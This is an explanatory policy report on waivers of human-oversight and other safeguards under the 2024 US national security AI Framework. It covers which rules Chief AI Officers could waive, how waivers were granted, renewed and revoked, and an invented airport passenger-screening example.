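# Waivers and Chief AI Officer accountability in US national security AI use

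## The 2024 framework for national security AI and how long it applied

On 24 October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on artificial intelligence, and the White House issued accompanying rules for agencies using AI in military, intelligence and related work. For the uses with the most serious risks, agencies had to keep human oversight of AI-based decisions and follow eleven other safeguards. The rules let each agency's Chief AI Officer waive any of the twelve for up to a year at a time. How binding the human-oversight duty was depends on whether an official could lawfully set it aside and whether anyone could stop the official from doing so. President Trump rescinded the rules on 5 June 2026, a little over nineteen months after they were issued.

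### Which systems and agencies the rules covered

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024; "the Framework") set rules for AI used as a component of a national security system, a term from federal information-security law. Under section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code, a federal information system qualifies if an agency or its contractor uses it for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking related to national security, or command of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. Systems critical to a military or intelligence mission also qualify, except for routine administrative software such as payroll. So do systems that are protected at all times because they handle classified information.

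The test applies to the system itself, regardless of which department owns it. Payroll software at the Pentagon would normally fall outside the category, while a tool for tracking terrorism suspects at the Department of Homeland Security could well fall inside it.

The Framework's parent document was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. It defined covered agencies as every agency in the intelligence community, plus any other federal agency when it used AI as part of a national security system. The Executive Office of the President, which includes White House staff, was exempt. The Framework made the heads of eight bodies responsible for carrying it out: Defense, National Intelligence, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury and Commerce. The head of any other department that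 used AI in a national security system was automatically responsible too.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy across the executive branch, issued separate rules for ordinary government AI, such as software for processing benefit claims. The split goes back to Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of October 2023, which called for a separate memorandum on national security. OMB implemented the order for civilian systems in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 had already made a similar division, largely leaving the security of military and intelligence systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

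For about seven months, national security systems had no equivalent of M-24-10. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*, a trade-press report from the day NSM-25 was issued, described the memorandum as filling a critical gap for the intelligence community. With the Framework in place, all federal AI use came under either M-24-10 and its successors or the Framework itself.

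### What the memorandum and the Framework contained

Most of NSM-25 dealt with visas for AI specialists, computing facilities, foreign espionage, and testing advanced models for biological and nuclear dangers, and had little to do with waivers. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies.

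In section 4.2, Biden ordered the Framework and set its minimum contents. It had to be public, serve as a counterpart to M-24-10, and be as consistent with OMB's policies as feasible. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a panel of senior officials from the departments concerned, had to approve it and could later amend it. Section 4.2 also directed agencies to develop waiver processes that would balance risk mitigation against the need to use AI in "critical agency missions and operations". The power to waive therefore came from the President's instruction, not from the Framework's drafters.

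The Framework had four pillars:

- Pillar I listed nine prohibited uses of AI, among them removing a human from actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons, and identified the uses that were permitted only with safeguards.
- Pillar II set out those safeguards and the terms on which a Chief AI Officer could waive them.
- Pillar III required a yearly inventory of high-impact uses, policies for managing data, and officials to oversee and report on the agency's AI.
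- Pillar IV covered staff training, protection for whistleblowers, and policies for holding developers, operators and users to account.

The waiver clause reached the safeguards in Pillar II only. It gave nobody power to waive a prohibition in Pillar I.

The safeguards applied only to *high-impact uses*. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. The relevant risks were to people's safety, privacy, liberties and rights, to national security, and to democratic values and international norms. Agencies had to check each existing or planned use against this definition.

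The Framework also listed seven kinds of activity that it presumed to be high-impact. It set a lower threshold for these, requiring only that the AI controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome. The list included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, determining a person's immigration classification, and producing finished intelligence analysis solely by AI. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, rather than the Framework, covered autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Framework also excluded testing under controlled conditions and most basic and applied research.

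An agency first exercised discretion when it classified a system, before any question of a waiver arose. If an intelligence analyst used a model's summary as one of several inputs to a report, the agency could reasonably conclude that the summary was not a principal basis for any decision. It would then not have to apply the safeguards, obtain a waiver or list the tool in its inventory. The list of presumed uses narrowed this discretion in the most sensitive areas, and department heads could add categories to it, but agencies decided for themselves how to classify any use not on the list.

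Once a use counted as high-impact, twelve *minimum practices* applied. Agencies had to assess the risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, and obtain an evaluation from a reviewer outside the development team where practicable. They had to look for discrimination and harmful bias, guard against over-reliance on the system, and train its operators. The seventh practice required human consideration or oversight of AI-based decisions. The other five covered channels for reporting misuse, regular monitoring, periodic human review, mitigation of newly discovered risks, and escalation to senior leaders. Four further safeguards protected federal employees, service members and people with job offers when AI affected decisions about them.

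A *waiver* was a written decision by the Chief AI Officer that an agency did not have to follow one or more of these practices for a specific AI application or component. The officer had to find that following the practice would increase certain risks, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

### The dates

The obligations did not all begin at once.

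| Date | Days after issue | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | 0 | Biden signs NSM-25; the White House issues the Framework |
| 23 December 2024 | 60 | Deadline for each covered agency to have a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board |
| 20 January 2025 | 88 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | 91 | Trump orders a review of actions taken under the revoked order |
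| 3 April 2025 | 161 | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | Deadline for agencies to begin following the minimum practices, and for departments to issue their own guidance |
| 5 June 2026 | 589 | Trump rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance |

The governance board was a committee of senior officials, normally under the Chief AI Officer, and agencies could use an existing body. The people who would run the system were due to be in place before Biden left office, but the practices they were to enforce or waive were not due until 92 days after he left. By then, his successor had put the whole policy under review.

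The Framework was rescinded 409 days after that deadline, a short time for a system built around one-year waivers. A Chief AI Officer who granted a full-year waiver on 22 April 2025 would have had to decide whether to renew it only 44 days before the rescission. Even if every agency complied on time, the Framework lasted long enough for little more than one full cycle of grant, annual review and renewal.

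### Legal force and practical status after January 2025

In November 2024, after the election, the law firm Covington noted in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that Trump had promised to rescind Executive Order 14110, but it could not tell whether he would rescind, replace or keep NSM-25. He revoked the executive order on his first day in office and left the memorandum in place.

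NSM-25 outlasted the order that had called for it, and it is fairly clear that NSM-25 and the Framework formally remained in force until June 2026. A presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order and stays in effect through a change of administration unless a later directive supersedes it or its own terms provide otherwise, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

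But the rules were under threat for much of that time. Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) required three White House officials to review immediately every policy, directive or other action taken under Biden's revoked order. These included NSM-25, since its first section described it as fulfilling a requirement of that order. The reviewers had to identify anything inconsistent with the new administration's AI policy or an obstacle to it (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*). One of the three was the National Security Advisor, to whom Chief AI Officers had to report their waivers.

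The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the day after the order, set out three ways the review might end. The administration could keep most of NSM-25 but cut its regulatory or reporting requirements, repeal Biden's main AI policies and start afresh, or repeal them without replacement. The first option bears most directly on waivers, because without its reporting rules the Framework would still have let Chief AI Officers grant waivers, but far fewer people would have been in a position to notice.

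Shaw pointed out that the President could informally direct the heads of national security agencies to stop implementing NSM-25, or to change how they implemented it, before he issued any new document. Such an instruction might leave no public trace, so the lack of a formal repeal is weak evidence that agencies were following NSM-25.

The best public evidence on NSM-25's status comes from *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a Just Security podcast episode recorded in April 2025, the week after OMB issued M-25-21. The host, Brianna Rosen, described NSM-25 as "still in place". Her guest, Joshua Geltzer, who was legal adviser to the National Security Council under Biden, thought the review presumably covered NSM-25 and said that on national security AI "we're in the wait and see mode". Geltzer knew the policy from the inside, but he had left government by then and was inferring its position from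 public documents. The episode supports the view that NSM-25 was still legally in force that month, but it was recorded before the minimum practices fell due on 22 April, so it is not evidence of whether agencies met that deadline.

OMB's new civilian memorandum, M-25-21 (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*), created a smaller difficulty. It excluded national security systems on the ground that other policies governed them, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* reported, which is a modest sign that the Framework still applied. But it also rescinded M-24-10, and one entry on the Framework's list of presumed high-impact uses consisted of activities in an appendix to that memorandum. The Framework provided for "successor policies" when it divided federal AI between the two regimes, but not in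 the list. Nineteen days before the practices fell due, part of the list therefore referred to a document that OMB had withdrawn. The Framework did not settle whether an agency should keep using the old appendix, turn to the new memorandum, or fall back on the general definition.

It is unclear what agencies did during the following 409 days. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 an outdated document that had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". If so, some agencies must have been complying with at least part of it. But the fact sheet was a justification for the repeal, and it gave no example of a project that the minimum practices had delayed. It is not good evidence that agencies carried out the risk assessments or kept humans in charge of decisions, or that Chief AI Officers thought they needed waivers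 before doing otherwise.

Outside reactions do not settle how far agencies had applied the Framework, because they judged the policies as written. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) treated the change as a real loss of protection. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw "more continuity than change." Either view of the text could be correct even if agencies had barely begun to apply the Framework.

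NSM-25 was rescinded on 5 June 2026, the date that the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives for its replacement, NSPM-11. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the Framework, but the phrase very likely includes it, because Biden ordered the Framework in NSM-25 and issued it on the same day. It is less clear whether NSPM-11 also rescinded the guidance that individual departments were supposed to write by April 2025. That guidance was arguably associated with NSM-25 too, but Trump also directed agency heads to update their existing policies once a new governance policy had been issued, which suggests that he expected some of those policies to survive in the meantime.

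## What human oversight was required and which parts could be waived

A Chief AI Officer could waive human oversight of a high-impact use but not several other rules that kept people in control, because those rules were in a different part of the Framework.

### The agency classified the use first

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* classified an AI use as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision with significant risks, but it did not define "principal basis" or "significant". It did not assign this judgment to a specific official, and it did not require agencies to record why they decided a use fell outside the definition.

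Both thresholds come from OMB's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and OMB had already narrowed them. According to the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024), OMB added the "principal basis" test after publishing its draft and, for the presumed uses, replaced "meaningfully influence" with "significantly influence".

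OMB deliberately left agencies this discretion. Some commenters had asked for an exhaustive list of risky uses. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that nobody could write a complete one, because the technology changes quickly and risk depends heavily on context. That is a fair point, but the lack of a complete list meant that agencies judged their own systems.

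The Framework's list of presumed high-impact uses limited that judgment. It had seven entries:

- tracking or identifying people in real time, solely by biometrics, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights
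- determining a person's immigration classification or admission to the United States
- the activities in Appendix I of M-24-10, if they occurred in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become usable as weapons
- operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behavior, autonomous spread or damage to critical infrastructure
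- using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis

The fourth entry was by far the broadest. Appendix I has 28 items, including facial recognition by police, license plate readers, social media monitoring and "applying kinetic force". But under the conditions attached to it, the appendix did not trigger the presumption when the military used AI to apply force abroad against foreigners.

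No entry covered military targeting as such. A tool that singled out a person as a threat would probably fall under the second. A tool that picked out vehicles or buildings for a strike overseas would not, and the agency would have to fall back on the general definition. Such a tool ought to meet that definition if commanders relied on it, though an agency could describe its output as one input among several. (The Framework left autonomous weapons to DoD Directive 3000.09, whose approval processes a Pentagon official called "well positioned" to absorb the minimum practices, in DefenseScoop's *How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House’s new rules* (2024).)

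The words "solely" and "sole" narrowed the list further. An agency that combined a face match with a phone's location was not relying solely on biometrics, so the first entry did not apply.

It is also unclear how an agency could rebut the presumption. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could find that a listed use did not meet the definition, and only with a documented risk assessment of that system in its context. The officer had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to certify it every year and publish a summary where the law allowed. The Framework had no such procedure. The more natural reading of "presumed" is that an agency could rebut the presumption without the paperwork OMB required, though the omission could also be read as making the presumption final.

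This made it easier to avoid the oversight requirements through classification than through a waiver, which required written findings and a report to the National Security Advisor. A low number of waivers would therefore have been weak evidence that sensitive systems had human oversight.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 505, required intelligence agencies to enter each of their AI models in a central registry once the office had designated that registry. This was only a partial check, because the directive did not require the entries to record how an agency had classified its AI uses.

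### The twelve practices and their qualifiers

Agencies had to follow the twelve minimum practices before using any high-impact system, whether new or already in service. The Framework did not number the practices, so the numbers below follow the order in which it listed them.

| No. | Practice | Words that left room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess purpose, benefits, risks and data | Metrics "as appropriate"; data checks "to the extent practicable" |
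| 2 | Test in a realistic context | "sufficiently" |
| 3 | Conduct an independent evaluation | "to the extent practicable" |
| 4 | Identify and mitigate unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Demographic comparisons "if applicable" |
| 5 | Develop processes against over-reliance | No qualifier, but no required result |
| 6 | Train and assess operators | "appropriate training" |
| 7 | Ensure human consideration or oversight | "appropriate"; "and/or" |
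| 8 | Maintain channels for reporting misuse | "appropriate processes and protections" |
| 9 | Monitor and test the system | "regularly" |
| 10 | Conduct periodic human reviews | "at appropriate intervals" |
| 11 | Mitigate emerging risks | "as appropriate" |
| 12 | Escalate risky uses to senior leaders | "appropriate processes" |

"Appropriate" qualifies seven of the twelve, including four of the five that bear most directly on human control (5, 6, 7, 10 and 12). "To the extent practicable" could matter just as much. An agency with a tight deadline, or too few reviewers with the right security clearances, could decide that an independent evaluation was impracticable and skip it. M-24-10 had no such qualifier for its own independent review.

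Under the first two practices, an agency "should not use" a system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, or if testing did not show that it would work as intended. The human-oversight practice included no such rule.

The Framework did not limit how many practices a Chief AI Officer could waive for a given application. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) accordingly described the power as covering "some or all" of the safeguards. In the intelligence community, it may have covered more than twelve practices, because ICD 505 let the community's Chief AI Officer add minimum practices to a common risk framework and let individual agencies waive the practices in it.

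### What the human-control practices required

Practice 7 required agencies to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions". This included establishing clear human accountability for those decisions and maintaining processes for escalation and senior approval.

The Framework defined neither consideration nor oversight. In ordinary usage, consideration means someone weighs a particular output before acting on it. Oversight can mean supervising a system as a whole, some of which can happen afterwards. The "and/or" between them let the agency choose. Suppose a model nominates 500 people a week for a terrorism watchlist. One agency has an analyst examine every name, while another has a supervisor check twenty names a month. Both could claim to comply without a waiver, provided the second agency judged sampling appropriate.

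At a minimum, Practice 7 required an agency to be able to name someone responsible for a system's decisions, unless its Chief AI Officer had granted a waiver. But that person could be answerable for a decision without having made it. Practice 7 did not require anyone to approve individual actions, and it did not guarantee the responsible person the time, information or technical means to stop one.

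M-24-10 required civilian agencies to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability, though agencies chose which decisions qualified. Where a person could not intervene fast enough, the system needed a fail-safe to minimize the risk of significant harm. The Framework required neither, although it covered military and intelligence systems whose errors could be more dangerous.

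The loose wording is defensible because the same sentence had to govern watchlists, malware and the handling of nuclear materials, and requiring a person to approve every action would not suit all of them. OMB gave the example of an automated safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. But the loose wording also made a waiver of practice 7 largely unnecessary. An agency was more likely to need a waiver for a practice with specific requirements, such as realistic testing.

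Human oversight also achieves little if the overseer approves whatever the system recommends. NSM-25 (White House, 2024) required agencies to manage the risk of automation bias, the tendency to favor automated suggestions and ignore contrary information. It also required them to manage the risk that operators who did not understand a system would be less able to exercise human judgment. Practice 5 required processes, including training, to reduce over-reliance, but it set no measure of success, such as how often reviewers should catch a deliberately planted error.

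Practice 6 required agencies to train and assess a system's operators. Operators had to know the system's limitations, its risks and how it was expected to fail, and to understand in general how it worked in the setting where they used it. The Framework left the length of the training to the agency and did not require refresher courses, whereas M-24-10 called for periodic training.

A Chief AI Officer could waive practices 5 and 6 and leave practice 7 in place. The agency would still formally have human oversight, but the overseer might not know how the system fails. Anyone who looked only for waivers of the human-oversight practice would miss this.

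Practice 10 required people to review whether the context, risks, benefits and agency needs had changed, separately from the monitoring in practice 9. OMB had made the same division in M-24-10 and explained to commenters that monitoring mainly looks for changes in technical performance, while human review assesses the use more broadly. Civilian agencies had to hold that review at least once a year and after any significant modification. They also had to repeat the real-world testing and involve an internal authority that had no part in developing or operating the system. The Framework replaced all of these requirements with review at "appropriate intervals". Chief AI Officers had to review every waiver annually, so a system could be checked more regularly with a waiver than without one.

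Under practice 12, agencies needed a process for sending uses with significant risks to senior leaders for approval. The process also had to cover uses that agency leadership determined could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy interests, or significantly affect international norms. Approval stayed inside the agency, so the leader who approved a risky use could be the same person who wanted the capability. In Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a collection of expert reactions, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, proposed a stronger check in which the council would lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, like those reportedly used for targeted killings.

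### Human-control rules beyond the reach of a waiver

In NSM-25, Biden called for waiver processes only for "high-impact AI use". The Framework did not explicitly rule out waivers for prohibited uses, but its waiver clause covered only the minimum practices. Liang (2024) interpreted the Framework the same way in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*.

Four of the nine prohibitions protected human control or human judgment.

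**Nuclear weapons.** Agencies could not use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. AI could still help to analyze warning data, for example, as long as people remained in the critical steps.

**Casualty estimates.** Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained personnel oversaw it, were responsible for the estimates, and exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These conditions amounted to minimum practices for testing and oversight, but the drafters wrote them into a prohibition, so no Chief AI Officer could waive them. A Chief AI Officer could, however, waive testing and oversight for a tool that labeled people as terrorists.

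The Framework prohibited AI from making the final determination of a person's immigration classification or admission to the country. AI could do everything up to that point, subject to the minimum practices. If a Chief AI Officer waived practices 5, 6 and 7, a human official would still have to make the final decision, but the Framework would no longer require relevant training for that official or any protection against over-reliance on the AI.

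**Intelligence reports.** Agencies could not circulate analysis based solely on AI without a sufficient warning to readers. They could waive human oversight of the analysis, but not this warning.

Nobody could waive the nine prohibitions, but an agency could interpret them narrowly. All nine applied to using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the forbidden thing, so if staff gradually stopped questioning a system's output, their agency could argue that it had never intended to remove them from the decision. Several prohibitions had other gaps. In Just Security's collection, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union criticized the ban on targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, because an agency can usually point to another reason.

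The duties in Pillars III and IV were also outside the waiver clause. A use operating under a waiver still had to appear in the annual inventory, and the agency still needed policies for holding developers, operators and users accountable. A waiver also could not set aside other law. When commenters worried that waiving a notice requirement in OMB's own practices might cancel constitutionally required notice, OMB responded that the practices added to existing law and did not replace it. The same logic applies to the Framework, which required agencies to comply with the law of armed conflict in any case.

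Under ICD 505, intelligence agency personnel also remained responsible for decisions and analysis derived from AI, and had to be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate. This rule was stronger than practice 7, which did not mention a power to reject anything. The rule was in a separate part of the directive from the minimum practices, so the directive's waiver provision did not apply to it. However, it bound only the intelligence community, and "when appropriate" left some discretion.

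### The unclear case of federal personnel

The four extra safeguards for federal personnel applied when AI was "a significant basis" for a decision about them. Agencies had to consult the workforce about the system, notify the people affected and obtain their consent, and tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision. Agencies also had to offer timely human consideration and a possible remedy to anyone who disputed a decision. No other part of the Framework gave affected people a way to take their case to a human. Toomey criticized the lack of such baseline protection for the general public, whom M-24-10 covered in civilian systems.

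Whether a Chief AI Officer could waive these four safeguards depends on whether they counted as minimum practices. The Framework put them under a separate heading, "Additional Procedural Safeguards", and required them "in addition to those practices required for high-impact AI", which suggests that they were not minimum practices and so could not be waived. But they fell within Pillar II, whose title refers to minimum practices for both high-impact and personnel-impacting uses. More importantly, in NSM-25 the White House had listed "additional safeguards" for personnel among the things the minimum practices must include. Liang also described waivers as available for uses affecting federal personnel, although he may have had only the twelve general practices in mind.

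The argument that these requirements could be waived is somewhat stronger, because the Framework was supposed to carry out NSM-25. The dispute may have had little practical effect, because agencies had to consult staff and seek consent only "as appropriate", and to offer human consideration only "where practicable". They could often have skipped these steps without a waiver.

The table below sorts the human-control rules, and the duties that supported them, by where they appeared.

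| Rule | Location | Could a waiver reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop for nuclear employment decisions | Pillar I, prohibited uses | No |
| Trained oversight of casualty estimates | Pillar I, prohibited uses | No |
| No final immigration determination by AI | Pillar I, prohibited uses | No |
| Warning on reports based solely on AI | Pillar I, prohibited uses | No |
| Processes against over-reliance | Pillar II, practice 5 | Yes |
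| Operator training and assessment | Pillar II, practice 6 | Yes |
| Human consideration and/or oversight, with clear accountability | Pillar II, practice 7 | Yes |
| Periodic human review | Pillar II, practice 10 | Yes |
| Escalation to senior leaders | Pillar II, practice 12 | Yes |
| Human consideration of disputes by federal personnel | Pillar II, additional safeguards | Unclear, probably yes |
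| Annual inventory, including uses under waiver | Pillar III | No |
| Policies for holding personnel accountable | Pillar IV | No |
| Power of intelligence personnel to reject AI findings | ICD 505, outside the Framework | No |

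## How a waiver was granted, renewed and revoked

A Chief AI Officer had to consult colleagues before waiving a minimum practice and report the waiver afterwards, but it could take effect without anyone else's approval.

### The instruction in NSM-25

In section 4.2(e)(ii) of NSM-25, the White House ordered agencies to create waiver processes, so even an agency that meant to apply every safeguard needed one. The process had to balance "robust implementation" of the safeguards with the need to use AI to "preserve and advance" critical missions and operations.

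The word "advance" set a low threshold, because an agency can advance a mission just by doing it faster or on a larger scale, and almost any useful AI tool could be expected to help with that. The Framework was stricter. It required an officer who relied on operational need to find that a safeguard would impede critical operations, and missing out on an improvement is not obviously an impediment. However, the Framework left out the balancing, so an officer could grant a waiver under this clause without weighing what the people affected would lose.

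In Just Security's collection, Ashley Deeks responded to this instruction by asking that agencies meet a strict standard before using a waiver to avoid the interagency review she proposed. The Framework had no such review, and the strictness of its waiver standard depended on which ground the Chief AI Officer chose.

### What the officer had to do first

The waiver clause in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required the Chief AI Officer to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials".

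The Chief AI Officer had to consult them but did not need their consent. The officer could grant a waiver the same day the privacy officer objected to it, without answering or recording the objection. The "or" was potentially a bigger weakness because, read literally, it let the officer consult the manager of the program that wanted the waiver instead of the privacy office. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they required privacy officers to report on every waiver, but an agency in a hurry could have relied on the wording.

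Each waiver had to be for "a specific AI application or component", so an officer could not suspend bias testing across a whole agency, or human oversight for every tool in a military operation. The reference to components fit the Framework's scope, which covered the AI functions inside an information system and not the whole system. But one component can serve many tools, and NSM-25 anticipated that agencies would replace some single-purpose tools with shared, multi-purpose AI. If thirty intelligence tools ran on the same language model, the wording could allow a waiver for that model, as a component, to cover all thirty.

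The risk assessment had to be "context-specific", which supports a narrower reading, because thirty tools are likely to have thirty different contexts. The narrower reading is better, but the Framework did not define "application" or "component".

The officer also had to make a written determination. The Framework prescribed no form for it, but the officer's later reports had to give the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence, so a competent determination would have contained all three. The officer had to find that fulfilling "the minimum practice" would cause one of the listed harms. Because that phrase is singular, an officer who waived five practices for one tool needed a finding for each, and a general statement that the safeguards were too slow would not have been enough.

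An officer had to base the determination on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The first of the twelve practices was itself a risk and impact assessment, so an officer could waive it only after assessing risk in some other way.

In a 2024 interview with Federal News Network, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticized the similar waiver power in OMB's civilian rules. He argued that agencies should never be able to waive impact assessments, and suggested that in an emergency they could do a short assessment first and a fuller one once the pressure had eased. The Framework partly matched this approach. It always required some assessment first, but this could be much thinner than the one it replaced, which had to cover the quality of the data and was also meant to cover possible failures and whether AI suited the task better than the alternatives.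 The Framework did not require anyone to complete the fuller version later.

### The three grounds

The officer had to find that following the practice would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations"
- create "exceptionally grave damage to national security"

Any one of the three grounds was enough for a waiver. All three concerned the harm from following a safeguard, and the officer did not have to make any finding about the harm from dropping it. The word "unacceptable" implies some comparison between the two harms, and a conscientious officer would have made one, but the clause did not explicitly require it.

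The **increased risk** ground was for safeguards that would themselves create risks. To check whether a system makes more errors for some ethnic or religious groups, an agency may have to collect data on ethnicity or religion that it would not otherwise hold, which puts people's privacy at risk. Human oversight can also reduce privacy. If software filters intercepted messages and discards most of them unread, requiring an analyst to look at each one could mean more government staff reading private correspondence.

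These are good reasons for an exception, but the ground also covered any other increase in risk, however small. Under M-24-10, this ground required risks to rise "overall", but the Framework did not include that word. An officer could therefore waive bias testing because the testing slightly raised the risk to privacy, even if it greatly reduced the risk of wrongful detention.

**Impeded operations.** The Framework defined neither "unacceptable" nor "critical" and left both to the officer's judgment. Following a safeguard always takes time and staff, and how much delay is unacceptable depends more on an agency's priorities than on facts. The operation had to be critical only to the agency, so screening visa applications could qualify even if no threat to the country was expected. The officer did not have to show that the agency had tried to hire more staff, narrow the tool's use or start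 later. Toh called the criteria in OMB's version "highly subjective and potentially also overbroad", and the criticism applies at least as well to the Framework, under which the public could see less of the results.

The third ground, grave damage, took its wording from the rules for classifying information. Under Executive Order 13526, officials classify information as Top Secret, the highest of three levels, if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The threshold is "serious damage" for Secret information and "damage" for Confidential information. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage.

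The Framework borrowed the phrase but applied it to the consequences of following a safeguard. In one respect it was stricter than the classification rule, because the officer had to find that compliance "would" create the damage, while a classifier only has to reasonably expect it. Few safeguards could meet that test. Ordinary delay would not be enough, but an independent evaluation might qualify if it meant disclosing a uniquely valuable intelligence source to more reviewers and the source was likely to be exposed as a result.

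The second ground was much easier to meet, and it made the third almost redundant. A safeguard that would do exceptionally grave damage to national security would nearly always impede a critical operation too, so an officer would have had little reason to argue the harder third ground. The exception is a case like the intelligence source, in which the harm comes from a leak and the agency's work could otherwise continue as normal.

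*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took a more favorable view of the clause. It described the ban on delegation and the annual review as measures to prevent excessive or unjustified waivers. These measures could have discouraged careless use of waivers, but they governed who decided and how often, and neither made the second ground harder to satisfy.

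### Taking effect, renewal and revocation

A waiver took effect when the Chief AI Officer granted it, without needing approval from the department head, the AI governance board, the privacy officer or the National Security Advisor. Because the officer reported a waiver only "upon granting" it, a tool could already be running without a safeguard by the time anyone outside the consultation learned of the waiver.

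A waiver could last up to a year, or for a shorter period if the Chief AI Officer chose. If nobody renewed it, it lapsed and the waived practice applied again. This was a useful default, since officials who forgot about a waiver would lose it. But the Framework did not limit the number of renewals or require a stronger case for later ones.

The Framework required officers to review all waivers annually and "determine whether to reauthorize each waiver", but it did not specify whether a renewal was a new grant, requiring a new risk assessment and a new finding. The natural reading is that it was, because the power to waive depended on both. But an agency could have read "reauthorize" as permitting a brief confirmation that circumstances were unchanged.

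Between annual reviews, the officer had to reassess a waiver after a significant change to "the conditions or context in which the AI is used". That would cover moving a tool from one country to another, or from foreign targets to Americans. It is less clear whether the rule covered a new version of the AI model used by the same people for the same purpose, although a new version can behave very differently and the original risk assessment was supposed to be specific to the system. The Framework also did not specify how the officer would learn of a change. Agencies would normally learn of one through the regular monitoring and periodic human review in practices 9 and 10, but an officer could waive both.

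The officer could revoke a waiver at any time but did not have to. For example, if an agency hired enough reviewers in March to end the staff shortage that had justified a waiver, the officer could still let the waiver run until September. The Framework provided no grace period after a waiver ended, so an agency that could not comply at once would have had to switch the tool off. This gave officers a reason to leave waivers in place and renew them.

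Only the Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver. Staff could prepare the case, but the officer could not delegate the decision. Within the Defense Department, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency each had a Chief AI Officer in addition to the Pentagon's. The ban on delegation made it clear who was responsible for each waiver, but similar cases could still be decided differently across the department.

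### A hypothetical waiver

This case is invented. A homeland security agency has an AI tool that compares air passengers' records with intelligence reports and flags people as possible national security threats. Officers at the airport use the flags to decide whom to question. The Framework's list of presumed high-impact uses included classifying people as threats, so the twelve practices apply. The agency has decided that "appropriate" human consideration under practice 7 means an analyst must check every flag before it goes to the airport.

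The tool produces 12,000 flags a week, and each takes an analyst 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 3,000 hours a week, or 100 analysts doing 30 hours of casework each. The agency has 20 analysts, who can check 2,400 flags a week, so the backlog grows by 9,600 a week. In a trial, analysts checked 1,000 flags and upheld 40. The Chief AI Officer waives the checks because of the volume.

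A careful written determination would make these points:

1. The waiver applies to the flagging model when the agency uses it to screen arriving air passengers, and to no other component or use.
2. It waives practice 7 only to the extent that an analyst must check each flag. The head of the screening unit remains accountable for the tool, and the process for escalating difficult cases continues.
3. The risk assessment covers this tool at these airports. In the trial, 96% of flags were wrong. If that rate holds, about 11,500 people a week could be wrongly flagged if nobody checks.
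4. Checking every flag would create an unacceptable impediment to a critical agency operation, because most passengers would have left the airport before an analyst reached their case.
5. The officer consulted the agency's privacy and civil liberties officer on 25 August 2025.
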